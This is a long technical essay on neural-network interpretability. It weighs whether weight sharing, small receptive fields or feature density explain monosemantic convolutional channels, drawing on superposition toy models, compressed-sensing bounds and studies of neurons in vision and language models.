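The same is true of the 20 edge types. A convolutional layer with 20 channels produces 20 numbers at each of 196 positions, so it has 3,920 units. A locally connected layer with 20 filters at each position also has 3,920 units. Both layers have to represent which edges are present and where, which makes 3,920 place-specific features, or one per unit. Weight sharing therefore doesn't change the ratio of features to units.

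The original calculation found a large advantage for the convolutional layer because it counted each edge type only once for that layer, but once per position for the fully connected layer. It also compared 512 fully connected neurons with 512 channels, which contain 100,352 units. A fully connected layer with 100,352 neurons would have about 26 neurons for each of its 3,920 features, the same ratio as 512 channels for 20 edge types.

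One version of the argument still holds despite this objection. Sharing weights lets a network with a limited number of weights have more units. A convolutional layer with 512 filters of 864 weights each has 442,368 weights. A locally connected layer with that many weights could have only 512 units in total, or 2.6 per position. The 20 edge types would then have to share 2.6 units at each position, which again gives almost eight features per unit.

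Weight sharing could reduce superposition if the number of weights limits a network's size. If computation is the limit, sharing makes no difference, because a locally connected layer performs as many multiplications as a convolutional layer with the same number of units and the same window. Gregor and LeCun make this point about their own network.

Weight sharing makes channels easier to interpret. The ten curve detectors in layer 3b of InceptionV1 each apply to a 28×28 grid, so ten descriptions cover 7,840 units. Researchers also get more examples of each channel's behavior. If a feature is active at 0.1% of positions, a single unit on a 14×14 grid will detect it about 10 times in 10,000 images, whereas the whole channel will detect it about 1,960 times. With that many examples, it is much easier to notice what the channel responds to, including any second meaning. This probably helped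 give convolutional channels their reputation for being readable, but it doesn't make any individual unit respond to fewer features.

### Units in locally connected networks

Units can become readable without sharing weights with their neighbors. Gregor and LeCun trained a locally connected layer on natural images, with a receptive field of 20×20 pixels for each unit. Neighboring units had separate weights, although the pattern of filters repeated every 20 pixels. The units became oriented edge detectors, much like those in the first layer of a convolutional network. When an edge shifted slightly, a neighboring unit could detect it, so the layer didn't have to learn every edge at every position within one receptive field.

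*End-to-end topographic networks as models of cortical map formation* (2023) reports a similar result in a network designed as an alternative to convolution. Units in the network's first layer preferred particular orientations, which varied less towards the edges of the image than at the center. The premise that a useful pattern can occur anywhere therefore seems only approximately true of photographs.

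In *Building High-level Features Using Large Scale Unsupervised Learning* (2011), Le, Ranzato and colleagues trained a much larger example, a nine-layer locally connected network with a billion weights, on unlabeled frames from 10 million YouTube videos. They tested how well each neuron could separate 13,026 images of faces from about 24,000 other images. The best neuron was correct 81.7% of the time, compared with 64.8% for always answering "no face". When they removed images with faces from the training data, the best neuron's accuracy fell to 72.5%, about the same as a simple linear filter's. The original network also had neurons sensitive to cat faces and human bodies.

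This test measures selectivity rather than purity. If the face neuron also responded to the fronts of cars, and cars seen from the front made up 1% of the non-face images, its accuracy would drop by less than one percentage point. Le and colleagues also looked at the 48 test images that activated the neuron most strongly, but the neuron could have a second meaning that appears only at lower activations. Like Gregor and LeCun, they used a training objective that penalizes activity in many units at once, which may itself encourage selective units. The results of both studies show that selective units don't require weight sharing, but they don't establish whether locally connected units are as pure as convolutional channels. Testing that would require training two networks that differ only in weight sharing and examining their units over the whole activation range.

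### Transformer MLPs share weights too

Even if weight sharing does make neurons more monosemantic, it couldn't explain why convolutional channels are easier to interpret than neurons in language models, because transformer MLPs also share their weights across tokens.

The counting argument works just as well for text. To detect 20 features of individual words, such as "die" as the German article, in a passage of 196 tokens, a layer with separate weights for each position would have to learn 3,920 features. An MLP layer shares its weights across positions, so it needs only 20 neurons. If this argument explained monosemantic channels, we would also expect monosemantic MLP neurons in language models and in vision transformers, which apply an MLP to each patch of an image.

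The number of positions that share weights doesn't explain why convolutional channels would be purer than neurons in language models. Layer 4a of InceptionV1 applies its filters at 196 positions, while current language models can process many thousands of tokens at once. If neurons became purer the more often a network reused their weights, language models should have the purer neurons. Transformers also receive information about the position of each token, but this isn't a relevant difference because convolutional channels can carry position information too.

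In the other version of the weight-sharing explanation, a channel with two meanings causes confusion at every position. This version works only if the harm grows faster than the benefit as the number of positions increases. If later layers use the information at each position separately, the harm and the benefit are both 196 times as large as at a single position, so the balance between them doesn't change.

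The balance can change when a network must detect whether something occurs anywhere in an image. A single dog's head makes the correct output yes, but a false signal at any position can produce a yes when there is no dog. If false signals occur independently at 0.1% of positions, about 18% of images will contain at least one. The harm from false signals grows with the number of positions, while the benefit of detecting the one dog stays the same.

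This may well discourage superposition in some layers, but the cause is the search over many positions, not the shared weights. 196 separately trained detectors with the same error rate would produce just as many false alarms. The same problem arises in transformers when an attention layer has to pick out one relevant token among thousands, so this version of the argument doesn't distinguish convolutional networks from transformers either.

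### Rotated copies of a feature

Rotation is a useful comparison because convolution shares weights across positions but not rotations. An ordinary convolutional network has to learn rotated copies of a pattern separately, just as a fully connected network has to learn translated copies.

Olah and colleagues found many families of such copies in InceptionV1. Besides the ten curve detectors, these include families of line detectors, edge detectors, and detectors for places where a fine pattern meets a coarse one. The weights rotate with the features, so each curve detector they examined gets positive input from earlier curve detectors at the same orientation and negative input from those at the opposite orientation.

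Members of other families differ in color or direction. Up to the seventh or eighth layer, detectors for a spot of one color surrounded by the opposite color come in several hues. In the middle layers, rotated copies become less common, and mirrored pairs, such as detectors for left-facing and right-facing dog snouts, become more common.

These copies can take up a lot of channels. Color-contrast detectors, for example, vary in both hue and orientation. Using 12 hues and 12 orientations would give 144 combinations but only 72 distinct detectors, because swapping the two colors is the same as turning the detector by 180°. The first layer of InceptionV1 has only 64 channels, and it uses many of them for other filters.

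Having to learn a pattern's rotated copies separately has a mixed effect on readability. Rotated families are especially common in the early layers, where channels are most readable, and curve detectors are the best-documented monosemantic channels. Needing many copies of a pattern therefore doesn't prevent a network from giving some of them their own channels. But Gorton used sparse autoencoders and found curve orientations that had no channel of their own, and one channel that responded to curves at two very different orientations. That channel is the rotational counterpart of a fully connected neuron that responds to the same edge in two distant places. This kind of sharing would be expected if there were more copies than channels.

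Researchers can also build weight sharing across rotations into a network. In a rotation-equivariant layer, one set of weights produces a family of rotated detectors, and rotating the image moves the response from one detector to another. Olah and colleagues trained such a network, loosely based on InceptionV1. They forced half of its neurons to come in sets of 16 rotated copies and the other half to respond equally to all rotations. They did not tune the network, and its accuracy was very poor, but its version of layer 3b still contained detectors for curves, object boundaries, sharp bumps and parted fur.

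They took this as confirmation that they had correctly identified the corresponding families in the ordinary network. They did not measure whether the equivariant network's channels were purer, and there is some reason to doubt it. The 16 copies still produce 16 maps of activations. If a layer has 480 maps, tying the weights in sets of 16 leaves 30 independent filters, but the layer still has as many units and as many features to represent. Having fewer independent weights would allow more maps, which could fill some of the gaps between curve orientations.

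Researchers could test this by comparing ordinary and equivariant networks of similar accuracy, first with equal numbers of activation maps and then with equal numbers of weights. If weight sharing itself makes channels purer, the equivariant network should have purer channels in both comparisons. If purity depends instead on the number of units available for each feature, the equivariant network should have purer channels only in the second comparison, where sharing lets it have more maps with the same number of weights.

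## Spatial locality: small windows and rare features at each position

Weight sharing leaves the number of features per unit unchanged. Spatial locality could reduce it, because a unit that takes input from a few pixels can't detect anything that doesn't fit into them. This limited-variety claim often comes with another, that each position in a convolutional layer has its own activation vector, so features in different parts of an image don't interfere with each other. The two claims have opposite consequences, because limited variety gives a network less reason to put several features on one channel, while separate positions reduce the interference that doing so causes.

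### Few patterns in a small window

A unit in the first layer of InceptionV1 has a receptive field of 7×7 pixels, or 147 numbers with three color values per pixel. An edge, a line, a color boundary or a bit of texture fits in this window, but a floppy ear is usually too big. Many versions of these small patterns differ so little that one filter can respond to all of them. The layer has 64 channels, so if no more than 64 patterns are worth detecting, each can have its own channel. Sharing a channel would then cause interference without making room for anything useful. The ReLU also favors features that line up with channels.

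The small-window argument depends on how many patterns are worth detecting, which window size alone doesn't determine. It also explains little about later layers, where windows are large. *This actually looks like that* (2024) puts the receptive field at the end of ResNet-50 at 427×427 pixels, which is larger than the 224×224 images such networks usually process. Other calculations give smaller sizes, and the region that actually influences a unit may be smaller than the theoretical receptive field. For this reason, *Object Detectors Emerge in Deep Scene CNNs* (2014) estimated receptive fields from the images that activated each unit most.

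### A separate vector at each position

Suppose an image has a floppy ear at the top left and a car's headlight at the bottom right. A fully connected layer has one activation vector for the whole image, so the directions for both features add up in that vector. A convolutional layer has one vector for the top left and another for the bottom right. Even if a single channel responds to both ears and headlights, its activation at the top left comes only from the ear.

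The next layer must still distinguish whether this activation means an ear or a headlight. *Finding Neurons in a Haystack* (Gurnee, Nanda and colleagues, 2023), a study of language models, calls this problem alternating interference, where one feature is present and the network must recognize that the other is absent. Simultaneous interference occurs when both are present at once. Separate positions prevent simultaneous interference between distant features, but not alternating interference.

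Simultaneous interference is usually the harder kind to filter out. In the pentagon example, the network correctly recovers a single feature at full strength, but when features 1 and 3 are active together, it outputs feature 2 instead. If features 1 and 3 are at different positions, each with its own vector, the same network recovers both correctly.

Separate positions therefore make superposition less harmful. This helps explain how a convolutional network could work well with polysemantic channels, but not why it would have monosemantic ones.

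### What global average pooling changes

Many image classifiers merge the positions near the end using global average pooling, which replaces each channel's activation map with its mean and leaves one vector for the whole image. Features from different positions then add up in that vector. In the pentagon example, adding the vectors from the two positions before reading them brings back the false reading of feature 2. Averaging differs from adding only in scale, which later weights can correct.

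Pooling also gives small false signals more influence. If an ear activates a channel at 2 of 196 positions, each with strength 1, the channel's average is about 0.01. A false signal of 0.02 at half the positions produces the same average.

A linear classifier loses nothing when each channel is averaged across positions. Brendel and Bethge (2019), in *Approximating CNNs with Bag-of-local-Features models works surprisingly well on ImageNet*, point out that a network gets the same result whether it averages the channels and then computes the evidence for each class, or computes the evidence at each position and then averages it. But after pooling, a network can no longer use a nonlinearity to remove false signals one position at a time.

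Keeping features apart therefore matters more in the layers just before pooling. This can't explain why early channels are readable, because the layers that follow them keep most positions separate. A 3×3 filter in the next layer combines nine positions, but it has different weights for each, so it can treat an ear on the left differently from a headlight on the right.

### How locality makes features rarer

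Locality also reduces how often a channel encounters each feature. Suppose a floppy ear appears in 5% of images and covers 2 of 196 positions when it does. Its density at a single position is

$$0.05 \times \frac{2}{196} \approx 0.0005,$$

or about 0.05%. Suppose headlights are equally common, equally small, and independent of ears in both occurrence and position. The chance of finding the two together is then much lower at a single position than in the whole image:

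| Case | Density of ears | Both features present |
|---|---|---|
| Whole image | 5% | 1 in 400 |
| One position | 0.05% | 1 in 3.8 million |

Even counting all 196 positions, the two features coincide at some position in only about one image in 20,000.

The rarity of features at each position should favor channel sharing, as it did in the toy models of Elhage and colleagues. Gurnee and colleagues explain the effect in terms of the two kinds of interference. If two features are each active with probability $p$, the benefit of representing them and the harm from alternating interference are both proportional to $p$, while the harm from simultaneous interference is proportional to $p^2$. Lowering $p$ from 5% to 0.05% makes the benefit at each position about 100 times smaller, but the harm from simultaneous interference about 10,000 times smaller.

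Real features aren't independent. An ear usually appears next to fur, so a channel that responds to both would often detect both at once. Pairing ears with headlights would be safer because the two seldom occur in the same place. This may be why polysemantic channels can combine unrelated things such as cats and cars, although the calculation doesn't establish that.

### When limited variety outweighs rarity

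The outcome depends mainly on whether the window leaves more useful features than there are channels. Suppose a layer has 512 channels and would have 5,000 features worth representing if each unit received the whole image. If a small window reduces these to 400, each can have its own channel. Making features share channels may then cause very little interference, but it would have no benefit. If the window reduces them only to 2,000, there are still about four features per channel, and each is rarer than before, so locality could increase superposition.

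This reasoning assumes that later layers use positions separately, that the features rarely coincide, and that even rare features reduce the loss enough to be worth learning. If a network ignores very rare features, their rarity can't cause superposition.

The ear example also exaggerates how rare features are in early layers. Edges and curves occur in most photographs, often at many positions. Curve detector 379 in layer 3b of InceptionV1 is active in 11% of cases, over 200 times as often as the hypothetical ear, though many of these activations are weak. Features in early vision layers may therefore be few enough and common enough for separate channels, but a small window doesn't guarantee this, because it depends on what photographs contain.

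### Short phrases in language models

Language provides a test of whether local patterns get their own neurons. A two-word phrase spans very little text, so if a narrow window were enough to make neurons monosemantic, the neurons that detect such phrases should be.

Gurnee and colleagues studied seven Pythia language models with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters. They used sparse probing, which trains a linear classifier to detect a feature from at most $k$ neurons. With $k = 1$, the classifier shows how well a single neuron can detect the feature. They looked for over 100 features in ten categories, including parts of speech, programming languages and facts about people.

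One category had 21 compound words, such as "social security" and "prime factors", whose meanings differ from those of their separate words. For each, the classifier had to distinguish text ending in the whole phrase from text ending in a pair with only one of its words in the right place. Many individual neurons separated the two almost perfectly.

Gurnee and colleagues tested the same neurons on a much wider range of text and found that the neurons also activated for a huge variety of unrelated phrases. One neuron in the second layer of the smallest model responded to "prime factors" and to the fragment "International Coven", although 16 of its 20 strongest examples in 10 billion tokens of training text were German words beginning with "Schönhe".

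Combining neurons worked much better. Three neurons in one layer each responded to "social security" and to many other things, but those other things differed from neuron to neuron. Adding the three activations therefore separated "social security" almost perfectly from every other token combination in the data, as one would expect from superposition.

The models' weights gave further support. Gurnee and colleagues' toy construction for packing many features into two dimensions required large input weights and strongly negative biases. In the models, they found this combination mostly in the first quarter of the MLP layers. This evidence is indirect, since weights could have these properties for other reasons.

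In the middle layers, Gurnee and colleagues found neurons that seemed to respond to a single broad context, such as French text, code in the Go programming language, or patent documents. Setting the French neuron to zero in the smallest model increased the loss on French text by an average of 8% and left other languages almost unaffected. In the largest model, removing one such neuron increased the loss by only 0.2%. They do not claim to have proved that these neurons are monosemantic, since a neuron could also respond to something too rare for them to notice.

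The French neuron is purer than the phrase neurons, even though recognizing French often takes evidence from many words. If window size alone determined purity, we would expect the opposite. The number of patterns seems to matter more than how far each one extends, since there are few languages and a great many phrases.

This study covers only one family of models and doesn't estimate what fraction of early neurons are polysemantic. Because of attention, an early MLP layer also isn't restricted to a small window by design, but the test doesn't require that restriction. The study shows that a pattern can be very local and still share its neurons with many others.

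### Neurons for individual tokens

A later paper, *Neurons in Large Language Models* (Voita, Ferrando and Nalmpantis, 2023), found many neurons with a narrow function in the early layers of the OPT language models, which have up to 66 billion parameters. To qualify, a neuron had to activate for between one and five tokens, whatever text came before. These tokens had to account for at least 95% of the neuron's activations, and the neuron had to be active at least 95% of the time when one of them appeared. Weak activations counted as well as strong ones.

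The largest model had 5,351 such neurons. Most of them detected variants of a single word, such as "school", "School" and "schools". Voita and colleagues also report neurons specialized for sequences of two or three tokens, and they found more of these in larger models.

They explain this with a version of the limited-variety claim. Early layers represent mostly shallow patterns, and there are few enough of these that a model with enough neurons can dedicate some to individual patterns. This seems plausible for single tokens. The detectors in the largest model together covered over 10,000 tokens, and different layers covered mostly different tokens.

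The disagreement with Gurnee and colleagues is smaller than it looks. The 5,351 detectors are a small minority of neurons, since they are spread over many layers with more than 35,000 neurons each. Most of the evidence for polysemantic neurons in the Pythia study concerns phrases in much smaller models. A language model could easily have some neurons for common words and use combinations of other neurons to represent a far larger number of phrases. Shabalin and Piotrowski's more recent result for Gemma is consistent with this, since the best single neuron was almost never active on the two-word phrases they tested.

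Voita and colleagues found that in some layers of the largest OPT model, more than 70% of neurons never activated on over 20 million tokens of varied text. This is harder to reconcile with a simple shortage of neurons, because it is unclear why features should have to share neurons in a layer with so many unused ones. Some of the unused neurons may detect patterns too rare to appear in the test data, as Voita and colleagues suggest. Others may have become stuck during training, since a ReLU neuron that never activates receives no signal to change its weights.

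### Convolutional filters on text

A convolutional network for text has a fixed window, whereas the window in MLP layers is narrow only because of what the neurons have learned. Jacovi, Sar Shalom and Goldberg (2018), in *Understanding Convolutional Neural Networks for Text Classification*, trained small networks to tell positive from negative reviews. Each filter covered two, three or four words and applied the same weights throughout the review. The network then kept only each filter's highest activation and passed it to a linear classifier.

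Jacovi and colleagues set a threshold for each filter to exclude activations that carried little information about the final decision. They then broke down each remaining activation into the contribution of each word and grouped phrases with similar patterns. They found that a single filter often detected several distinct families of phrases. One filter for restaurant and business reviews responded to phrases such as "was super intriguing", where the last word contributed most, and to phrases beginning with "go wrong", where the first two contributed most. The first group made up 83% of the phrases and the second 17%.

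The second group, like the first, is evidence of a positive review, because reviewers mostly write "go wrong" in sentences such as "you can't go wrong". Under a loose standard, this filter therefore has one meaning. The networks in the experiments also had only 10 or 50 filters, so they had to combine phrases somehow. Even so, the result is evidence against the idea that a small window and shared weights are enough to restrict a filter to one kind of pattern.

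### Token pairs and pixel patches

The number of possible inputs can't explain why small windows seem to help with images but not with text. Pythia's vocabulary of about 50,000 tokens gives about 2.5 billion possible pairs, far fewer than the roughly $5 \times 10^{21}$ possible values of a 3×3 patch of gray pixels with 256 brightness levels.

The relevant count is the number of these inputs a network needs to tell apart. Making an edge slightly brighter or turning it by a few degrees changes the pixel values but not much else, so one filter can cover a huge number of patches. But changing one word in a phrase can change its meaning completely, so a detector for "social security" is of no use for detecting "social media".

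Most of the 2.5 billion token pairs never occur or aren't worth detecting, but if even one in 10,000 were useful, there would be 250,000 useful pairs. The smallest Pythia model has 2,048 neurons per MLP layer, and the largest has 16,384. Longer phrases add many more candidates. Gurnee and colleagues think that GPT-3 probably stores facts about more people than it has neurons (roughly 5 million), and most names span at least two tokens.

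Phrases are also unusually easy to put in superposition. Only one two-token sequence can end at any given token, so two of them can never cause interference at the same time. A phrase is either present or absent, which makes it easier to distinguish a true signal from a weaker false one. But an edge can have any contrast, and a faint edge may produce the same activation as interference from a strong one. Gurnee and colleagues therefore expect features that vary continuously to be harder to superpose. This difficulty could help keep edge channels pure even when edges at different angles rarely occur in the same small patch, but it is unrelated to the size of the window.

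A narrow window helps only if few useful patterns fit into it. Short stretches of text clearly don't meet this condition. Small image patches may, but how repetitive they are in real photographs has to be measured.

### Image networks with restricted windows

The most direct test would change only the window size of an image network. BagNets, introduced by Brendel and Bethge, come close to this. They are versions of ResNet-50 that replace many of the 3×3 filters with 1×1 filters, so units in the last layer take input from at most 9×9, 17×17 or 33×33 pixels, depending on the version. Each patch produces 2,048 channel activations. A linear classifier turns these into evidence for each class, and the network averages the evidence over all patches.

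A BagNet with 33-pixel windows had the correct class among its top five guesses for 87.6% of test images. With 17-pixel windows, the figure was 80.5%, about the same as AlexNet's. Much of image classification can evidently be done using small patterns, without information about how they are arranged.

Brendel and Bethge describe BagNets as more interpretable in the sense that one can see exactly how much each patch contributes to the decision. For example, the network recognized tench, a kind of fish, partly from fingers against a greenish background, because people often hold up the fish in photographs. These contributions show which patches support a class, but not whether an individual channel responds to fingers alone or to fingers and something unrelated.

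*Shape or Texture* (2021) examined what BagNet neurons encode and found that smaller windows led to more neurons for texture and fewer for shape. This doesn't show that smaller windows make channels more monosemantic, because a texture channel can be just as polysemantic as a shape channel. There seems to be no published comparison of channel purity between BagNets and ordinary networks.

Such a comparison should be feasible. Zimmermann, Klindt and Brendel (2024), in *Measuring Per-Unit Interpretability at Scale Without Humans*, automated a two-image test like the one that Colin and colleagues gave to people. They used a model of image similarity in place of participants and scored more than 70 million units in 835 vision models. (GoogLeNet had the highest average score of all, so the network behind much of the work on readable channels may be an unusually favorable example.)

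Their score would need changes to test locality. It averages each channel over all positions, which merges responses from different places, and it uses only extreme activations. A better test would show patches the size of the channel's window, drawn from the full range of activations. The patches should also be the same size for every network compared, because a tight crop contains fewer distractions and could make a channel easier to interpret without making it more monosemantic.

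Purity should rise as the BagNet window shrinks from 33 to 17 to 9 pixels if limited variety is the stronger effect, and fall if rarity is. The comparison would be somewhat confounded, because BagNets with smaller windows are less accurate and all BagNets shrink the grid less than ResNet-50 does. But it would still be a much better test than comparing early and late layers of a single network.

### Why the trend with depth can't decide the matter

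If the limited-variety claim is right, channels should become more polysemantic with depth, as windows widen and more patterns fit into them. InceptionV1 appears to show this trend, but experiments with human participants found no significant decline in monosemanticity with depth for channels in ResNet50 and VGG16. Even a clear trend wouldn't show that wider windows caused it.

Features also become more complex in later layers. *Analyzing biological and artificial neural networks* (2018) describes a progression from edges to textures to object classes. A floppy ear is rarer than an edge, and a particular breed of dog is rarer still. Superposition theory predicts that rare features share channels more, so polysemanticity could increase with depth even if window width had no effect.

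Widening the window can also raise density, because a unit with a wider window can detect the same ear from more positions. If every unit in the 14×14 grid received the whole image, the ear's density at each position would rise from 0.05% to 5%. In real networks, the shift towards more specific features counteracts this increase, and the balance could differ between layers. Zimmermann and colleagues found that a layer's location affects how interpretable its units are, but we can't separate these causes by location alone.

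BagNets could also help here, because their 1×1 filters add depth without widening the window. Researchers could therefore compare successive layers with the same window size. If channels became more polysemantic across those layers, wider windows couldn't be the cause. The case for locality would be much stronger if purity changed only at the remaining 3×3 layers, where the window does widen.

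## How feature count and density create pressure to share neurons

A small window changes how many features are worth detecting and how often each occurs, and the feature-density explanation depends on both. Once a layer has more features than neurons, some features must either share neurons or go unrepresented, and how often features occur (their density) strongly influences which happens.

### When sharing is worth the interference

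Suppose a network can store only one number and has to recover two features from it. Each feature is present with probability $p$, independently of the other, and its strength when present is uniformly distributed between 0 and 1. The loss is the squared error on feature 1 plus $I$ times the squared error on feature 2, where the importance $I$ is at most 1.

One option is to store feature 1 and ignore feature 2. The best guess for feature 2 is then always its average, $p/2$, and the expected cost is $I(p/3 - p^2/4)$. The other option is to store the difference $x_1 - x_2$ and use a ReLU to read feature 1 from positive values and feature 2 from negative ones. This works perfectly unless both features are present, in which case each reading is too low by the smaller of the two strengths. The expected cost is $(1+I)p^2/6$, so sharing is the better option when

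$$p < \frac{4I}{2+5I}.$$

For equally important features, sharing is beneficial at any density below 57%. If feature 2 is a tenth as important as feature 1, the density has to be below 16%, and if it is a hundredth as important, below 2%. Elhage and colleagues trained small networks on this problem and also found sharp boundaries between ignoring the extra feature, sharing, and giving it the whole dimension.

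"Toy Models of Superposition" tested the effect of feature count with 400 equally important features and 30 dimensions. Once features far outnumbered dimensions, adding more made almost no difference. The number of features the network stored per dimension depended on their density. A low feature count can therefore relieve the pressure to share neurons only if it is close to the number of neurons. If a layer has 500 neurons and 10,000 equally common and important features, halving the feature count to 5,000 should barely reduce that pressure.

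### Toy networks with neurons

These models have no nonlinearity in the middle layer, so they show how many features a network represents but not whether individual neurons respond to more than one feature. Elhage and colleagues therefore added a ReLU to the middle layer, which gives it a privileged basis. Their smaller network had to reproduce ten features with five neurons, and each feature was 75% as important as the one before. They trained 1,000 networks for each case and examined the one with the lowest loss.

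| Density | Features with their own neuron | Features that share neurons |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 and above | 5 | none |
| 0.2 to 0.5 | 3 | 3 in two neurons |
| 0.15 | 2 | 5 in three neurons |
| 0.12 | 1 | 6 in four neurons |
| 0.05 to 0.08 | none | 8 in five neurons |
| 0.04 and below | none | each feature uses a pair of neurons |

In the second row, one feature activates the first shared neuron, another activates the second, and a third activates both. In the last row, five neurons form ten pairs, so each of the ten features can have its own pair.

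This task doesn't need the ReLU. When Elhage and colleagues gave the middle layer biases, training tended to make the biases positive, so the neurons behaved as if they were linear. The researchers therefore switched to a task that does need the ReLU, computing the absolute value of each feature. The simplest method uses two neurons per feature, since $|x| = \text{ReLU}(x) + \text{ReLU}(-x)$.

The larger network had 40 neurons for 100 features, each feature 80% as important as the one before. At feature densities of 1.0 and 0.3, every neuron was monosemantic. At 0.1, a few neurons were slightly polysemantic, and at 0.03, a small number were highly polysemantic and represented features of low importance. More neurons were highly polysemantic at 0.01, and all of them were at 0.001.

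At high density, the network keeps its neurons clean by leaving out most of the features. With two neurons per feature, 40 neurons can handle at most 20 of the 100 features. Importance falls so steeply that those top 20 account for about 99% of the total, so the network loses little by ignoring the rest. If all 100 were equally important, it would lose 80%. Someone who inspected only the neurons would find 40 clean ones and no sign of the missing features. Readable channels in an image network could likewise mean that the network ignores many minor patterns, rather than that images contain few of them.

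At intermediate densities, many neurons had a large weight for one feature and smaller weights for others. Nearly all of their strongest activations would come from the main feature, while weaker ones would come from a mix of features. This resembles what Shabalin and Piotrowski found in Gemma, where neurons looked much cleaner at their highest activations.

The network also limited how much one feature interfered with another that shared its neuron. For example, a neuron might have incoming weights of 2 for feature A and −1/2 for feature B, and outgoing weights of 1/2 for A and 2 for B. When A is 1, the neuron's activation is 2, which gives the correct output of 1 for A but a false output of 4 for B. When B is −1, the activation is 1/2, which gives the correct output of 1 for B and a false output of only 0.25 for A. A second neuron that responds to A pushes the output for B below zero, and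 the final ReLU sets it to zero.

### How many features fit

Compressed sensing, a branch of mathematics, studies how to recover a long list of mostly zero entries from a smaller number of measurements. The toy networks do this with a very restricted method, so the limits of compressed sensing also apply to them. Elhage and colleagues derive the bound

$$m = \Omega\big(-n(1-S)\log(1-S)\big).$$

Here $m$ is the number of dimensions, $n$ is the number of features, and $S$ is their sparsity, so $1-S$ is their density. The logarithm is natural, and $\Omega$ means "at least an unspecified constant times". The bound comes from the standard result that recovering $n$ numbers, of which at most $k$ are nonzero, requires on the order of $k\log(n/k)$ dimensions. Elhage and colleagues replace $k$ with the average number of active features, $n(1-S)$.

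In *Towards a mathematical theory of superposition*, Ivanitskiy, Jasper and colleagues (2026) prove that the toy model's own readout, $\text{ReLU}(W^{T}Wx+b)$, identifies exactly which features are present, with high probability, as long as their expected number is at most on the order of $m/\log n$. About $n(1-S)\log n$ dimensions are therefore enough. The proof assumes that each feature is either present or absent, independently of the others, and that the feature directions are spread out evenly with little overlap.

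For 10,000 features, with all unknown constants set to 1, the two results give:

| Density | Features active on average | Dimensions needed at minimum | Dimensions that are enough |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 1,000 | 2,300 | 9,200 |
| 0.01 | 100 | 460 | 920 |
| 0.001 | 10 | 69 | 92 |

At a density of 0.001, both results allow more than 100 features per dimension. At 0.1, the minimum still allows about four, but the readout is guaranteed to work only with almost as many dimensions as features. The absolute-value network barely used superposition at that density, so the guarantee may be the better guide for common features. However, the tasks differ and the constants are unknown.

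The bound limits how many features a network could recover, but doesn't predict how many it will store after training. Its proof assumes that the network recovers every feature accurately, whereas a trained network can ignore unimportant ones. The formula also fails for very common features. At a density of 1 it gives zero dimensions, even though 10,000 independent features that are always active would need 10,000. And because the formula counts dimensions, not neurons, a layer with enough dimensions for all its features may still have polysemantic neurons.

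Both results also depend on which features occur together. For 10,000 features with random directions in 512 dimensions, again with constants of 1, the readout can handle about 56 active features if they occur independently. Ivanitskiy and colleagues guarantee only about seven if the readout must work for every possible combination.

### Rarer features in deeper layers

In Elhage and colleagues' experience, the share of polysemantic channels in InceptionV1 rises with depth, which they attribute to the rarity of the higher-level features in later layers. In the absolute-value network, lowering feature density from 0.1 to 0.001 turned nearly all the neurons from monosemantic to polysemantic. If features become rarer by a similar factor between the early and late layers of an image network, we would expect polysemantic channels to become more common with depth.

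They apply the same reasoning to the first MLP layer of language models, where they often find extremely polysemantic neurons. This layer may have to distinguish the meanings of a single token in different languages, such as "die" in English, German, Dutch and Afrikaans. Such features are very rare because each is active only on one word in one language. This supports the density explanation, because density can explain why the mixed layers come late in an image network and early in a language model, while depth alone can't.

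But Elhage and colleagues didn't measure feature density in either kind of network, so they could be fitting the explanation to trends they already knew about. The trend with depth is also uncertain, since it wasn't clear in ResNet50 or VGG16. Later layers also differ from earlier ones in how many features they could usefully represent and how important each feature is, and both of these matter in the toy models, along with density.

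### Features that occur together

The toy results above assume that features occur independently. Prieto, Stevinson and colleagues (2026), in *From Data Statistics to Feature Geometry*, instead had networks compress lists of which words occur in pieces of internet text. They found that interference between correlated features can help. For example, if "goal" and "match" often occur in the same text and their directions overlap, "goal" produces a signal for "match" that is often correct. The networks arranged words by how they occurred together and still used ReLUs to avoid false positives.

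This weakens the prediction that common features will have separate channels. A channel that responded to both ears and fur might cause little confusion, and people might read it as a detector for furry animals and so count it as monosemantic. Channels that respond to unrelated features, such as cats and cars, are harder to explain this way.

In *Spectral Superposition*, Ivanov, Oozeer and colleagues (2026) similarly distinguish two reasons a model might share dimensions. It might reuse dimensions for marine biology and abstract algebra to save space, since the two topics almost never come up together. It might also put the days of the week in a shared set of dimensions because their order matters. Only the first kind of sharing is a response to superposition pressure. But their analysis covers feature directions and doesn't establish how either kind of sharing affects individual neurons.

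Frequent features may also distort the results of sparse autoencoders, which researchers use to check for mixing. According to the theory in *The Rate-Distortion-Polysemanticity Tradeoff in SAEs* (2026), sparse autoencoders produce mixed latents when two features are often present at the same time, even if the features are uncorrelated. For example, two independent features that are each active half the time coincide 25% of the time. A sparse autoencoder could therefore merge common features that the network represents separately, which would make a layer with dense features look more mixed than it is.

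### Mixed neurons without a shortage

Low superposition pressure explains monosemantic channels only if it causes them rather than just making them possible. Neurons can become polysemantic even when there are enough for each feature to have its own.

*Incidental polysemanticity*, a preliminary report by Lecomte and colleagues, describes how two features can come to share a neuron by chance. A network's weights are random before training, so some neuron happens to match a given feature slightly better than the others do. Training strengthens the match, and a penalty on total activity pushes the feature onto that one neuron. If the same neuron is the best initial match for dogs and for airplanes, it may end up representing both.

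With $m$ neurons, any two features have a $1/m$ chance of colliding, meaning that they start out with the same best neuron. With 512 features and 1,024 neurons, there are 130,816 pairs of features and about 128 expected collisions. In the toy model, a collision lasts only if one feature makes the activation positive and the other makes it negative. That happens about half the time, which leaves about 64 mixed neurons in a layer with twice as many neurons as features. Collisions become unlikely only when the number of neurons approaches the square of the number of features, or about 262,000 here.

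The mechanism can't work in exactly this form in a convolutional channel, because a ReLU removes negative activations. Lecomte and colleagues suggest that features could also share a neuron harmlessly if they occur in different contexts, but the main experiment doesn't test this. *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (2026), a review, reports that later work observed incidental polysemanticity in trained models too.

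In *Towards Combinatorial Interpretability of Neural Computation*, Adler, Alistarh and Shavit (2025) found mixed neurons in a network with ordinary ReLUs. They grouped 16 true-or-false inputs into eight pairs and trained a network with 16 neurons to output "true" if both members of any pair were true. One neuron per pair would have been enough, but the network spread each pair over several neurons, and one neuron responded to four pairs. For example, the pair of inputs 3 and 11 used six neurons. Inputs 3 and 4, which belong to different pairs, shared only two neurons, so they produced a much weaker signal, which other neurons helped to cancel.

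These features were not rare, since on average four of the 16 inputs were true. Adler and colleagues suspect that there are many more solutions with overlapping neurons than without, so training is more likely to find one, but they haven't proved this. The task also puts little pressure on the network to keep the pairs separate. The network has to output whether any pair is true, not which one, so a neuron that responds to four pairs already computes part of the answer.

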